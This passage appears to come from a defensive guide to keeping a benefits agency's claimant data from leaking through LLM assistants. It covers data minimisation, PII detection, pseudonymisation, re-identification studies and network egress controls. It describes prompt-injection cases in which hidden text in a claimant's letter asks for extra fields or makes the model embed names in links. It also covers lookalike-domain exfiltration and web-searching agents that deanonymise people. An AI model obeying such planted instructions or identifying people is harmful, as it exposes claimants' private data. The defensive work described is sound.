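In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) argued that choosing only between sharing and withholding data is too crude. Their system can also make data less specific, so that a travel assistant receives the user's departure area, Paris, but not the home address. A model applies rules drawn from example conversations and is given neither the outsider's messages nor the assistant's query. A separate filter converts the outsider's messages into fixed fields, such as a price or a date, which gives the outsider little opportunity to persuade the assistant.

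The tests covered 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance scenarios. Without protection, 88.5% of the privacy attacks on GPT-5 in the travel scenarios succeeded. This fell to 29.3% with less specific data alone and 7.8% with both defences, while the ratings of the travel plans rose slightly. Across all three areas, an average of 16.8% of privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded with both defences. This wider average may be the better guide for a benefits agency, because its claims are more like insurance claims than travel plans.

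Some agents work by reading a screen, which could be useful with an old case system that has no other interface. They often send a description of everything on the screen to a remote model, including notifications and unrelated windows. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a small local model between the screen and the remote model. It scores each screen element from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for how much the task needs it. The software then removes unneeded elements, masks those that are needed but sensitive, and keeps the rest. In 662 test cases, this cut the leakage of unneeded sensitive content to 10.1% of what the full screen would have exposed, and kept 94.9% of the elements the task needed. Filtering by sensitivity alone kept 4% of the needed elements. The researchers did not measure whether an agent could finish the task with the elements that remained.

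### Splitting the work between a local and a remote model

An agency may want a stronger model than it can run itself. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a local model rewrites each query without its private details, sends the new version to a remote model, and combines the reply with the original query to write the final answer. *Privacy-R1* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small program to send each sentence of a query to either the local or the remote model.

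Both groups used the same 237 queries that people had sent to ChatGPT, including job applications and quoted emails. A language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the original. The results below use Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one.

| Method | Answers judged good enough | Private items sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, full query | 88.2% | 100% |
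| Remote model, private items removed | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| Local rewriting (Li and colleagues) | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Sentence routing (Hui and colleagues) | 86.1% | 4.5% |

Rewriting scored four percentage points higher than the local model alone, a difference of nine or ten answers out of 237. People who checked a sample of the quality judgements agreed with the judge only 65% to 71% of the time, so the gain may not be real. The models were small ones from 2024, so the gap may be different now, but an agency should test the local model by itself before building anything more elaborate.

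Hui and colleagues trained their program with a reward of *G* − λ*L*², where *G* is 1 for a good enough answer and 0 otherwise, *L* is the share of private items sent out, and λ sets the penalty. At their default of λ = 5, sending a tenth of the items lowers the reward by 0.05, while sending half lowers it by 1.25, more than the 1 earned by a good answer. In a medical test with a different local model, raising λ from 1 to 20 cut leakage from 15.5% to 1.2%, but it also cut the share of good answers from 90.1% to 79.2%. A system trained this way will send private data if the expected gain in quality is large enough. An agency with no legal right to send a field can't accept that trade-off, and the researchers advise against using the system where exposure must be impossible.

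Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a rewriter to judge whether the task needs each detail in a query. A peanut allergy matters to a question about snacks for a hike, but not to a request for help with a Python script. At least one unneeded sensitive item remained in 8.0% of the general test queries and 4.2% of the medical ones. A second check, by a language model that also looked for indirect clues, flagged some kind of leak in 68.4% of the rewrites, though it may have flagged some details that the task needed. The most common problem was a combination of details that could together identify someone. The rewriter also sometimes made up sensitive details, such as a pet Chihuahua in a query about a sick child.

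The five-field letter has a mild form of the combination problem. With six benefit types, two decisions, 50 reason codes, 30 possible deadlines and ten languages, there are 180,000 possible combinations for 12,000 files, so a rare one might match a single claimant. Sending "28 days" instead of a date reduces the number of combinations to 6,000. In either case, only someone who already knew a lot about a claimant could make the match.

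A stronger remote model may need less private data. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a search for the smallest disclosure that keeps an answer useful. With GPT-5, the search could remove 85.7% of the sensitive details and make another 8.6% less specific, whereas 69.7% had to stay unchanged with a very small model.

For calculations, the remote model may not need any real figures. *ReCast* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that changes the topic and numbers of a problem, asks the remote model for a program that solves it, and recovers the real answer locally. A benefits agency could obtain a formula for a housing supplement without sending anyone's income. However, *PAAC* (2026) reports that a remote model given an altered bank balance ($1,500) and rent ($980) did the subtraction itself instead of calling the calculation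 tool. The local system therefore had no step to repeat with the real figures.

*Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) found that when a local model and a remote model write an answer together, word by word, private material could leak even if the file stayed on the local machine. This happens because the remote side receives each word as the local model helps to choose it.

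### Where minimisation falls short

**Free-text notes.** A caseworker's notes may record a change of address, a suicide attempt and a neighbour's phone number in one paragraph. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested their minimiser on structured fields and did not address this problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues cited it as a reason all-or-nothing filtering fails, since useful and private information often appear in the same sentence. The agency can leave notes out by default, have a local model answer narrow questions about them, such as whether the claimant has reported a move since March, and send only the answers to the remote model. The local model will sometimes be wrong, so the caseworker needs a link to the original note.

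Some tasks need the whole file, because an appeal summary or a search for contradictions may draw on any field. Suppose 400 of the assistant's daily requests are like this and the other 3,600 need only the letter's five fields. The 400 would account for 16,000 of the 34,000 values sent and all of the identifiers. It therefore makes sense to run these requests on the agency's own hardware, even if the answers are somewhat worse. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) summarises a compromise called Minions, in which the remote model divides the job into simple steps and a local model carries them out on the full text.

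Existing permissions may already be too broad. A folder that someone shared with a whole department for a project years ago may still be open to everyone. Few people would come across it by browsing, but an assistant that searches by meaning can find it in seconds, and a correct permission check will allow the access. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* describes a defence that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless fragments into something sensitive even when the permissions on each document are accurate.

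The agency should correct the widest permissions first. It can build the assistant a separate search index from a short list of approved collections without waiting to fix the rest. Veera also advised giving each agent its own identity with limited rights. If the database requires both the caseworker and the assistant to have access, the assistant can't read an old shared folder until someone deliberately gives it permission.

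A request can make unneeded data look necessary. For example, a claimant's letter might say in hidden text that the agency can't process the appeal without a bank account number and the file of another tenant at the same address. If the model can ask for more fields through a tool call, it may ask for those. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes this weakness in systems that derive permissions from the wording of a task, since a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

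The best response is to set the list of fields before the model reads the letter. An attacker who takes over the decision-letter task can then obtain only five values from the file. This makes the assistant less flexible, because a letter may reveal a genuine need for more data, such as when it reports a new disability that changes which rules apply. The caseworker can then choose a different task or approve an extra field.

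Approval only works if it is rarely needed. If one request in 50 needs an extra field, the agency will have 80 approvals to review a day, or about two a week for each caseworker. If half of all requests do, each caseworker will have ten a day and will probably start approving them without reading them. The approval screen should show the field and the person it concerns, and leave out the model's explanation of why it needs the data, because the attacker may have written it.

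## Detecting and redacting sensitive content

The decision letter built from five fields needs no redaction, because the agency knows exactly what the application sends. Caseworkers' notes, claimants' letters and typed questions are harder, since a name or a diagnosis can appear anywhere in them. Before such text leaves the agency, a detector has to find the sensitive items so that other software can remove or replace them.

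### How detectors find sensitive items

The simplest detectors look for a format. A Social Security number has nine digits, and a regular expression (a formula describing a pattern of characters) can find every string of that shape. Many harmless strings have the same shape, but some identifiers contain check digits that help to rule them out. To test a payment card number with the Luhn formula, software doubles every second digit, starting from the one before last, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of ten, so about one random number in ten passes. International bank account numbers have a stricter test based on division by 97, which about one random string in 97 passes. Social Security numbers have no check digit. A few ranges are never issued, but about 89% of random nine-digit numbers fall outside those ranges and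 could be real.

Redaction software often mistakes ordinary numbers for personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes a review of 4,648 tutoring messages that a data provider had already redacted. In 65% of them, the provider's software had removed something that was not personal data. More than 99% of the supposed driving-licence numbers and 93% of the supposed phone numbers were false alarms, presumably because the pupils were doing sums. Benefit calculations contain a similar mixture of numbers.

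Names have no fixed format, so software finds them with named-entity recognition (NER), in which a trained model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that appears in many of the tests below, combines NER with patterns. NER uses the surrounding words, so it can often identify "Rose" as a person in "Rose rang on Tuesday". It does worse with initials, misspellings and names that were rare in its training data. In the tutoring messages, Presidio missed 159 names.

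A benefits agency has a list of its claimants, which the makers of general tools lack, so it can use exact data matching. It converts each identifier in its files into a hash, a fixed-length code that is normally hard to reverse. The filter then hashes each number and possible name in an outgoing request and looks for a match among the stored hashes. A random nine-digit number would match one of the agency's 12,000 Social Security numbers only about once in 83,000 tries, so there are almost no false alarms. The hashes must use a secret key, because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers and a thief with a list of unkeyed hashes could quickly try them all.

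Exact matching misses a number with one wrong digit and anyone who isn't in the database, such as a neighbour who reported a fraud. Common surnames produce too many false matches, so the rule should require a surname plus another detail, such as a date of birth.

Document fingerprinting detects passages copied from longer texts, such as an agency's fraud-screening criteria. The software hashes overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores some of the hashes. If several hashes from an outgoing text match the stored ones, the text probably contains part of the document. This works well for copied paragraphs, but it can miss a language model's summary, which may not share a single run of eight words with the original.

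Internal papers sometimes contain passwords or access keys, which often have no recognisable format. An entropy test measures how varied the characters in a string are, using the formula *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each character's share of the string. The word "supplement" scores 2.9 bits, while a random 40-character key typically scores about 4.8. A filter might flag anything above 4.5, but it would also flag some harmless document codes. It would miss Social Security numbers, because nine digits never score more than 3.2.

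A language-model classifier uses the context of the whole passage, so it can recognise that "the only midwife on the island" identifies someone. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, note that rewording easily defeats rule-based detectors, whereas detectors based on meaning produce more false alarms. Classifiers are also slower, and hidden instructions in a claimant's letter may influence them. If the classifier runs on an outside service, the agency has to send out the full text before it has been checked. The classifier therefore needs to run somewhere the agency has already approved for the unredacted record. One option is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that an agency can download.

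Combining detection methods usually helps. The system in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) uses both pattern matching and a language model. Across 13 countries and regions, it found 60.5% of the personal data, compared with 36.2% for named-entity recognition and 43.7% for GPT-4o alone. A detection counted only if it marked exactly the right characters, but a system that misses anywhere near 40% of identifiers is still far from sufficient.

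### Where to check, and what to do with a match

The caseworker assistant needs detectors at four points. The first is the prompt, where a caseworker may paste in anything. The second is retrieved text, but only the free text needs checking because the application can drop structured fields by name.

The software can apply its strictest rule to tool-call arguments. A web search about housing supplements never needs a claimant's name or number, so the software can block any search that contains one. The model's answer to the caseworker needs a more complicated rule, because the caseworker is allowed to see the claimant's details. A link or image address in the answer could send those details to another server, so the software should check addresses before the browser loads anything. It should also check letters to claimants for other people's names.

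When a detector finds something, the agency can block the request, redact the item or warn the user. Blocking is safest but frustrates people. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of requests, it blocks 40 legitimate ones a day, or about one a week for each caseworker, and some of them will be tempted to use a public chatbot instead. Redaction lets the work continue, but a false alarm may remove a payment amount or a deadline without the caseworker noticing. A warning suits cases where the caseworker may have a good reason to continue, but it doesn't protect a record that is illegal to transfer. CISA's warnings about ChatGPT uploads don't seem to have stopped any of them.

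How sensitive a detector should be depends on the text it scans. The test set in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) separates settings where real personal data is likely, and missed items are worse than false alarms, from settings where a low false positive rate is more important. An agency could likewise use a sensitive detector on case notes and a less sensitive one on questions about published rules.

Detectors normally examine one message at a time, so they may miss a secret that an attacker splits across several requests or hides in an unusual encoding. The exact-match list can at least include canary records, which are fake files whose appearance in any message signals a leak.

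### Replacing names and restoring them

Deleting every name can make a note impossible to follow. Pseudonymisation instead replaces each identifier with a placeholder that only the agency can map back to the original. An agency might apply it to a note that reads, "Maria Alvarez rang. Her son Daniel moved out on 3 March, so Mrs Alvarez now lives alone at 14 Mill Lane."

The detector marks the names and the address. The software works out which mentions refer to the same person and gives each person one placeholder. The provider receives "PERSON_1 rang. Her son PERSON_2 moved out on 3 March, so PERSON_1 now lives alone at ADDRESS_1." The agency keeps a mapping table that links each placeholder to the original words. The software restores those words in the model's reply before showing it to the caseworker.

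The placeholders must be consistent. If "Mrs Alvarez" became PERSON_3, the model could count a third person at the address, which might change the benefit. Conversely, a father and son both called Daniel Alvarez may get the same placeholder, and the model will then assign the father's income to the son.

Anyone who has both the mapping table and the provider's copy can undo the pseudonymisation. The agency should encrypt the table, store it separately from the prompt logs and delete it when the conversation ends, unless record-keeping rules require otherwise. If the agency calculates placeholders from names, it should use a secret key, because otherwise an outsider could run the same calculation on a list of likely names and match the results. Starting new numbering for each conversation also helps, because if Maria Alvarez were PERSON_4821 in every request for a year, the provider could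 assemble her history without learning her name.

Restoration can fail in several ways. When the model writes a letter in Spanish, it may turn PERSON_1 into PERSONA_1, which the software doesn't recognise. It may also choose the wrong gender, swap two people or invent a PERSON_4 that isn't in the table. The software can catch unknown placeholders by checking each one against the table, and the caseworker will probably notice any that remain. Swapping two people is more dangerous because the finished letter looks normal.

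Realistic fake names avoid some of the grammatical problems. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, replaced sensitive details in scanned documents with plausible synthetic ones and found that this changed none of a classifier's decisions on 445 CVs. Sorting documents by type is an easy test, though, because the type doesn't depend on whose name is in the document. An obvious placeholder is safer for official letters, because if the software fails to restore a fake name, the claimant receives a letter addressed to someone else.

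*Redakto* (2026) describes an existing redaction tool that sits between the user and the model and can also connect to the model's tools. In most of the cases tested, redaction did not make the text much less useful.

The software should restore real names only in visible text and in calls to approved internal tools. If the model queries the case database for PERSON_1's payment history, the software has to restore the name for the search to work, but it must not restore names in a web search. It must not restore them in link addresses either. An attacker's hidden instructions could make the model put PERSON_1 into a web address, and replacing that placeholder with "Maria Alvarez" could expose her name to the attacker.

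*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's GDPR still applies to pseudonymised data, from which only the direct identifiers have been removed. An agency should therefore send pseudonymised files only to services that its table permits.

### How much gets through

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Even with 99% recall, more than 1% of requests can leak an identifier, because a request usually contains several and one miss is enough for a leak.

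Suppose each of the assistant's 4,000 daily requests includes 12 identifiers, and the detector finds each identifier with a probability of 99%. If its errors are independent, it finds all 12 with a probability of 0.99¹², or 88.6%. The other 11.4% of requests, about 454 a day, leak at least one identifier. Raising the detection probability to 99.9% reduces this to about 48 requests a day.

Minimisation reduces leaks nearly as much as that tenfold improvement in the detector. If it leaves only two identifiers in the free text of each request, a detector with 99% recall misses at least one in 1 − 0.99², or 2.0%, of requests, which is about 80 leaks a day. Both improvements together reduce that to eight.

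Errors are rarely independent. A detector that misses a foreign surname once will probably miss it throughout the note. In the extreme case, the detector would miss either none or all of a request's 12 identifiers, and only 40 requests a day would leak, but each would leak all 12. The expected number of missed identifiers is 480 a day whether or not the errors are independent.

Krčo and colleagues measured how leaks increase with the number of identifiers in a text. The weakest tool in this part of their test, which swaps words for similar ones partly at random, failed on 33% of texts with one direct identifier. If errors were independent, it would fail on about 86% of texts with five, but it failed on 94%. Assuming independence therefore gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, though the estimate was slightly too low here.

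Results also depend on what counts as a miss. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) counts an identifier as leaked if any fragment of it survives. This rule is sensible for a rare surname, but perhaps too strict when only the word "Street" survives from an address.

### How detectors perform on realistic records

No detector in the recent public comparisons comes near 99% recall across all kinds of personal data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test covering 51 types of personal information in 25 languages and reports results for five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The high-sensitivity group includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

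| Detector | Overall F1 | Recall on high-sensitivity items |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER (small general-purpose detector) | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio's score is low partly because its standard categories leave out some of the items tested, such as criminal offences, but an agency that installs it with the default settings would get the same result. Presidio found only 2% of partial identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, while Claude found 84%. The language models did best in all 25 languages. They may do less well on real notes, because synthetic text tends to state details such as a person's religion more clearly.

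Scores vary widely between tests. *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten older datasets, and every system tested on it had an F1 score below 0.14. Presidio scored highest but found nothing for most of the 48 types of data.

Krčo and colleagues instead measured how often an attacker could still identify someone after redaction. They generated texts, such as doctors' appointments and chatbot conversations, about 100 invented people whose details matched US census data, then had GPT-4.1 guess the missing details. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

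| Redaction tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial tool) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |

The researchers chose people with rare combinations of details, so the rates would be lower for a random group of claimants. Azure did well mainly by removing a lot of text, including text that wasn't sensitive. GPT-4.1 kept more of the original but used more computing power.

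Presidio's results varied widely by language. In a smaller test with details in standard form, the share of people identified rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. The results for Azure and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. A benefits agency that tests its detector only on English notes could therefore badly underestimate the leaks from Spanish-speaking claimants' letters.

Scanned letters add another source of error, because optical character recognition (OCR) has to turn the image into text first. Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026), in *LeakageBench*, collected 500 pages of invoices, forms, emails and letters. On average, a page contained about nine names, contact details or reference numbers that could identify someone. The best system they tested missed at least one of these identifiers on 96.8% of the pages that contained any.

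That figure probably overstates the leaks. The system had to draw a box that closely fitted each item and also give it the right label, so a name hidden behind a box marked "address" counted as a miss. An agency that sends only text to the model can avoid placing boxes by running OCR itself and redacting the result, but it would still face misread characters. If OCR reads a 1 as a letter l, the number no longer matches the pattern or the agency's list, but a person can easily work out what it was.

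Larson and Leach found personal data in 15,956 of the 400,000 pages in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents that researchers have used since 2015. The pages included 2,342 Social Security numbers. An agency's scanned archive may well contain unexpected personal data too.

Since published scores vary so much, an agency has to test detectors on its own records. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) provides a reasonable example to follow. Its developers set aside 300 notes from a Belgian hospital before training and tested on another 100 from a general practice. They measured the shares of core identifiers and harmless text that the system removed, so that a system couldn't score well by deleting everything.

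The test sample must be large enough to support the recall claimed for a detector. If the detector misses none of 300 independent identifiers, the agency can be about 95% confident that the detector's recall is above 99%. To show recall above 99.9% with the same confidence, the agency needs about 3,000 identifiers, again with no misses.

### Identifying people from what remains

Removing every name and number from a record doesn't make it anonymous. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on a film website. These attacks needed structured data or a lot of manual work, so ordinary prose had some protection.

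Language models removed much of that protection. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

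The researchers then used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, organisations and other details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Redaction helped most when the user had stated the attribute outright, cutting accuracy by 41 percentage points, and least when people had found the attribute very hard to infer, cutting it by less than eight.

Someone's city and age may not be enough to identify them. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) reported that leading models could identify people in Wikipedia articles with the names masked, but struggled with anonymised Swiss court decisions. The Swiss result offers little reassurance to agencies with similar records, because the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's and newer attacks also use web search.

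In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent that could search the web summaries of 338 people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names, links and usernames removed. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The users had all linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who wanted to stay anonymous. The same method identified an estimated nine of 33 scientists in interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed, although the researchers couldn't be certain those matches were correct.

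*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports the newest and most detailed results. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. Fifteen combinations of models and settings tried to name the person in each interview, most of them with up to ten web searches. Wen and Li knew who each interview was about, so they could check every answer.

The five best each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of those used models that anyone can download, so an attacker needn't depend on a provider that might refuse the request. The models' confidence ratings were also useful. For the six strongest combinations with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. An attacker with thousands of stolen records could therefore pursue only the high-confidence matches.

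Three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Blocking an attacker's web access would not have protected those people.

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already named the person interviewed. When they masked names and other entities with Presidio, the models' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one model still named the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job combined with a project and a period of years.

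Most benefits claimants have probably published less about themselves than these people had, so the rates don't apply directly to them. But a case note may mention a factory closure, a rare illness or an accident that the local paper covered, and the agency can't easily tell which of its 12,000 claimants could be identified from such details. A thief who obtained the provider's copy of the notes could try to identify all of them for between $12,000 and $48,000, at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid.

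### Making the details less specific

The simplest way for the agency to make claimants harder to identify is to generalise details, such as by replacing a village with a region or a date of birth with a decade. If its notes mention a claimant's town, year of birth and sex, then 30 towns, 60 birth years and two sexes give 3,600 combinations, with between three and four claimants on average for each. Using decades instead of years leaves 360 combinations, with about 33 claimants each.

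Those are averages, and a man in his nineties in the smallest town may still be the only claimant who fits that description. The software therefore has to count how many claimants share each combination of details and suppress a detail when there are too few. British guidance for health data sets the minimum at five, according to Krčo and colleagues. This works for a known list of fields but is much harder in free text, where the identifying detail could be a pet, an injury or an unusual job.

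Software can often replace exact dates with relative ones. "The claimant lost her job 12 days before she applied" keeps the interval without giving either date. Software can also shift all the dates in a case by the same random number of days. This preserves the order of events, but it can move a claim across the date when benefit rates changed.

A language model can rewrite identifying clues in free text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a method in which a model with web access first lists the kinds of detail that might identify the person. A second model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. The software then compares the original with the rewrite to find the passages that changed, generates several replacements for each, and chooses the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally safe,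 it chooses the more informative one.

The test used 53 real interviews whose subjects an agent had already apparently identified. After each treatment, three models with web search tried again to identify them. The last column shows how much of the information linking a person's background to their experiences and opinions was still recoverable.

| Treatment | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
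|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a detailed prompt | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with a short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The new method clearly gives the best compromise in this test, but it loses about a quarter of the information. A researcher studying general attitudes might accept that loss, but a caseworker preparing an appeal can't, because the missing detail may decide the case.

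The first step also poses a problem for an agency, because the web-enabled model works from the original text and its searches may reveal the details the agency wants to protect. The agency could instead list risky details in advance, but with a fixed list of eight attributes, the number of people identified rose to between 3 and 14. Krčo and colleagues found a similar weakness in the earlier rewriting method. With an exact list of the relevant details, only 2% of people remained identifiable from details in standard form, but this rose to 44% when the method used a random five of the 15 details on that list.

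Differential privacy is the main method with a mathematical guarantee. It adds randomness so that changing the input changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The version in the table applies this limit to each word or fragment. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is already a weak guarantee, yet the text was useless. At ε = 140 the guarantee is practically meaningless, and two-fifths of the information was still lost. Differential privacy works much better for statistics about many people, where the randomness largely averages out, than for a letter about one person.

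Wen and Li found that replacing identifying details with plausible false ones cut models' average success rate at identifying people from 75.1% to 34.2%. Removing the riskiest passages had about the same effect, cutting it to 35.1%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details are also a poor choice for a benefits file, because the model may use them in its reasoning. Replacing a name with a placeholder is harmless by comparison, since entitlement to benefits doesn't depend on a person's name.

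Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced the average to 21.6%, the lowest of all. An attacker would leave that instruction out, and an agency's own assistant could still leak names through its searches despite it. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned pages that contained it. One model sent eight queries, two of them with the person's real name, and then gave an empty answer. A filter that checked only the answer would not have detected that the search company had received the name.

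## Restricting where the system can connect

A network rule can block a transfer based on where the data is going, so unlike redaction, it doesn't depend on identifying anything in the data. The usual approach is to deny connections by default, as in NIST's control SC-7(5). For the caseworker assistant, this means starting with no access to other computers and allowing destinations one at a time.

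### Isolation and the proxy

The agency first puts the application and its tools in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, with no route to the internet. Developers sometimes write a list of permitted sites into the application's code instead, but a software library that opens its own connection would bypass that list.

The isolated environment can then connect to the outside only through a proxy, a server that checks each outbound request and forwards or refuses it. The proxy has to run outside the isolated environment so that an attacker who takes over the assistant can't change the rules. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes such a system for programming agents, explains why a firewall rule based on numeric IP addresses isn't enough. To the operating system, downloading a software package and sending data to an attacker both look like an encrypted connection to some address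 on port 443. The system therefore blocks every outside connection except the one to its proxy, which checks the method, full web address and contents of each request.

The proxy has to decrypt requests to read their contents. The agency can install its own certificate in the isolated environment so that the proxy can decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. The proxy then handles claimants' files in readable form, so it and its logs must be inside the authorisation boundary. A proxy that doesn't decrypt requests can check only the host name, which the program making the request supplies. Anthropic warns in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that code could exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list.

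### Hosts, names and redirects

The proxy needs a list of exact host names. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested whether a web page could get an AI agent to send a secret to a server whose name resembled a trusted one. OpenAI's GPT-4o sent it in 40% of trials with one such name and 70% with another. Software that compares the whole name would block both. Administrators still need to know what each entry covers. In GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent, for example, an entry for a domain also permits all its subdomains.

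The rules should also limit the HTTP method, which is the type of request, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits its Codex cloud agent to GET and two other methods that normally only read. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry a claimant's name in the web address. For a site that hosts published rules, the proxy can also accept only the addresses of pages that the agency knows exist.

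Before a program connects to a host, it normally asks a resolver to convert the host's name into an IP address. This lookup can itself leak data. If a program looks up a name that contains a claimant's number and falls under an attacker's domain, the lookup can reach the attacker's name server even if the firewall then blocks the connection. The isolated environment should therefore have no resolver of its own. The proxy should do the lookups, and only for names on the list.

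The proxy must also check the address that a permitted name resolves to, because that address may be internal. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private address ranges, internal names, administrative services and cloud metadata endpoints unless there is a clear operational need. A metadata endpoint is an address inside a cloud system where programs can often get login credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted name that resolves only to the user's own machine or to a metadata endpoint. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name gave. The proxy skips this check when it forwards traffic to a corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy does the lookup, so an agency that has one would need to run the check there.

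A web server can also answer with a redirect, which sends the program to another address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason that lists of trusted sites are not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker may be able to pass data through a permitted site to one that isn't permitted. The proxy should check each redirect against all the rules, as it would a new request, and stop after two redirects.

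### Credentials

The assistant's tools need keys to log in to other services. If a key is in the model's context, an attacker can steal it like any other text and use it from another computer. The proxy should therefore hold the keys and add them only to requests it has approved. Claude Code can give programs a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real key only for hosts that an administrator has named. But by default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read most of the computer's files, including those that contain credentials, so someone has to list which files to protect.

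An attacker can still misuse a key through the assistant by requesting something the tool is allowed to do, so each key should have few rights. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) recommends separating tools that read private memory from tools that can send data over the network, and limiting how much each tool can send, even to approved hosts.

### Links and images on the caseworker's screen

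The caseworker's browser runs on a staff computer, so its requests don't pass through the assistant's proxy. An image in an answer can therefore leak data even if the assistant has no internet access. The simplest fix is for the application to remove remote images before displaying the answer. The agency can also add a content security policy, which limits where a page can load material from. If the policy lists only the assistant's own server, the browser won't fetch images from anywhere else. Zenity Labs lists Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini among the products that use such a policy.

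Such a policy generally doesn't stop someone from clicking a link. The application can make links to approved government sites clickable and show other addresses as plain text. Chat software needs a separate setting for link previews, which PromptArmor points out can leak data as soon as the agent replies. According to Willison (2024), an application that posts to Slack can turn off previews for each message.

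General-purpose assistants can't limit links to a few official sites. ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address with a claimant's name added is unlikely to be in the crawler's index. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the warning can show the information the request would transmit.

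In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger judged that the index made attacks more complex but did not solve the problem. Claude's web-fetch tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, though Willison (2026) reported a flaw in that design in July. A benefits agency can limit addresses more strictly because it needs far fewer pages.

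### Other chatbots on staff devices

None of these rules would have stopped the CISA or New South Wales uploads to ChatGPT. An agency can't realistically block every website that staff haven't asked for in advance, so it has to block known chatbots at its web gateway, usually with a list that a supplier updates, and accept that new ones won't be on it for a while. Laptops need the same block when staff work from home.

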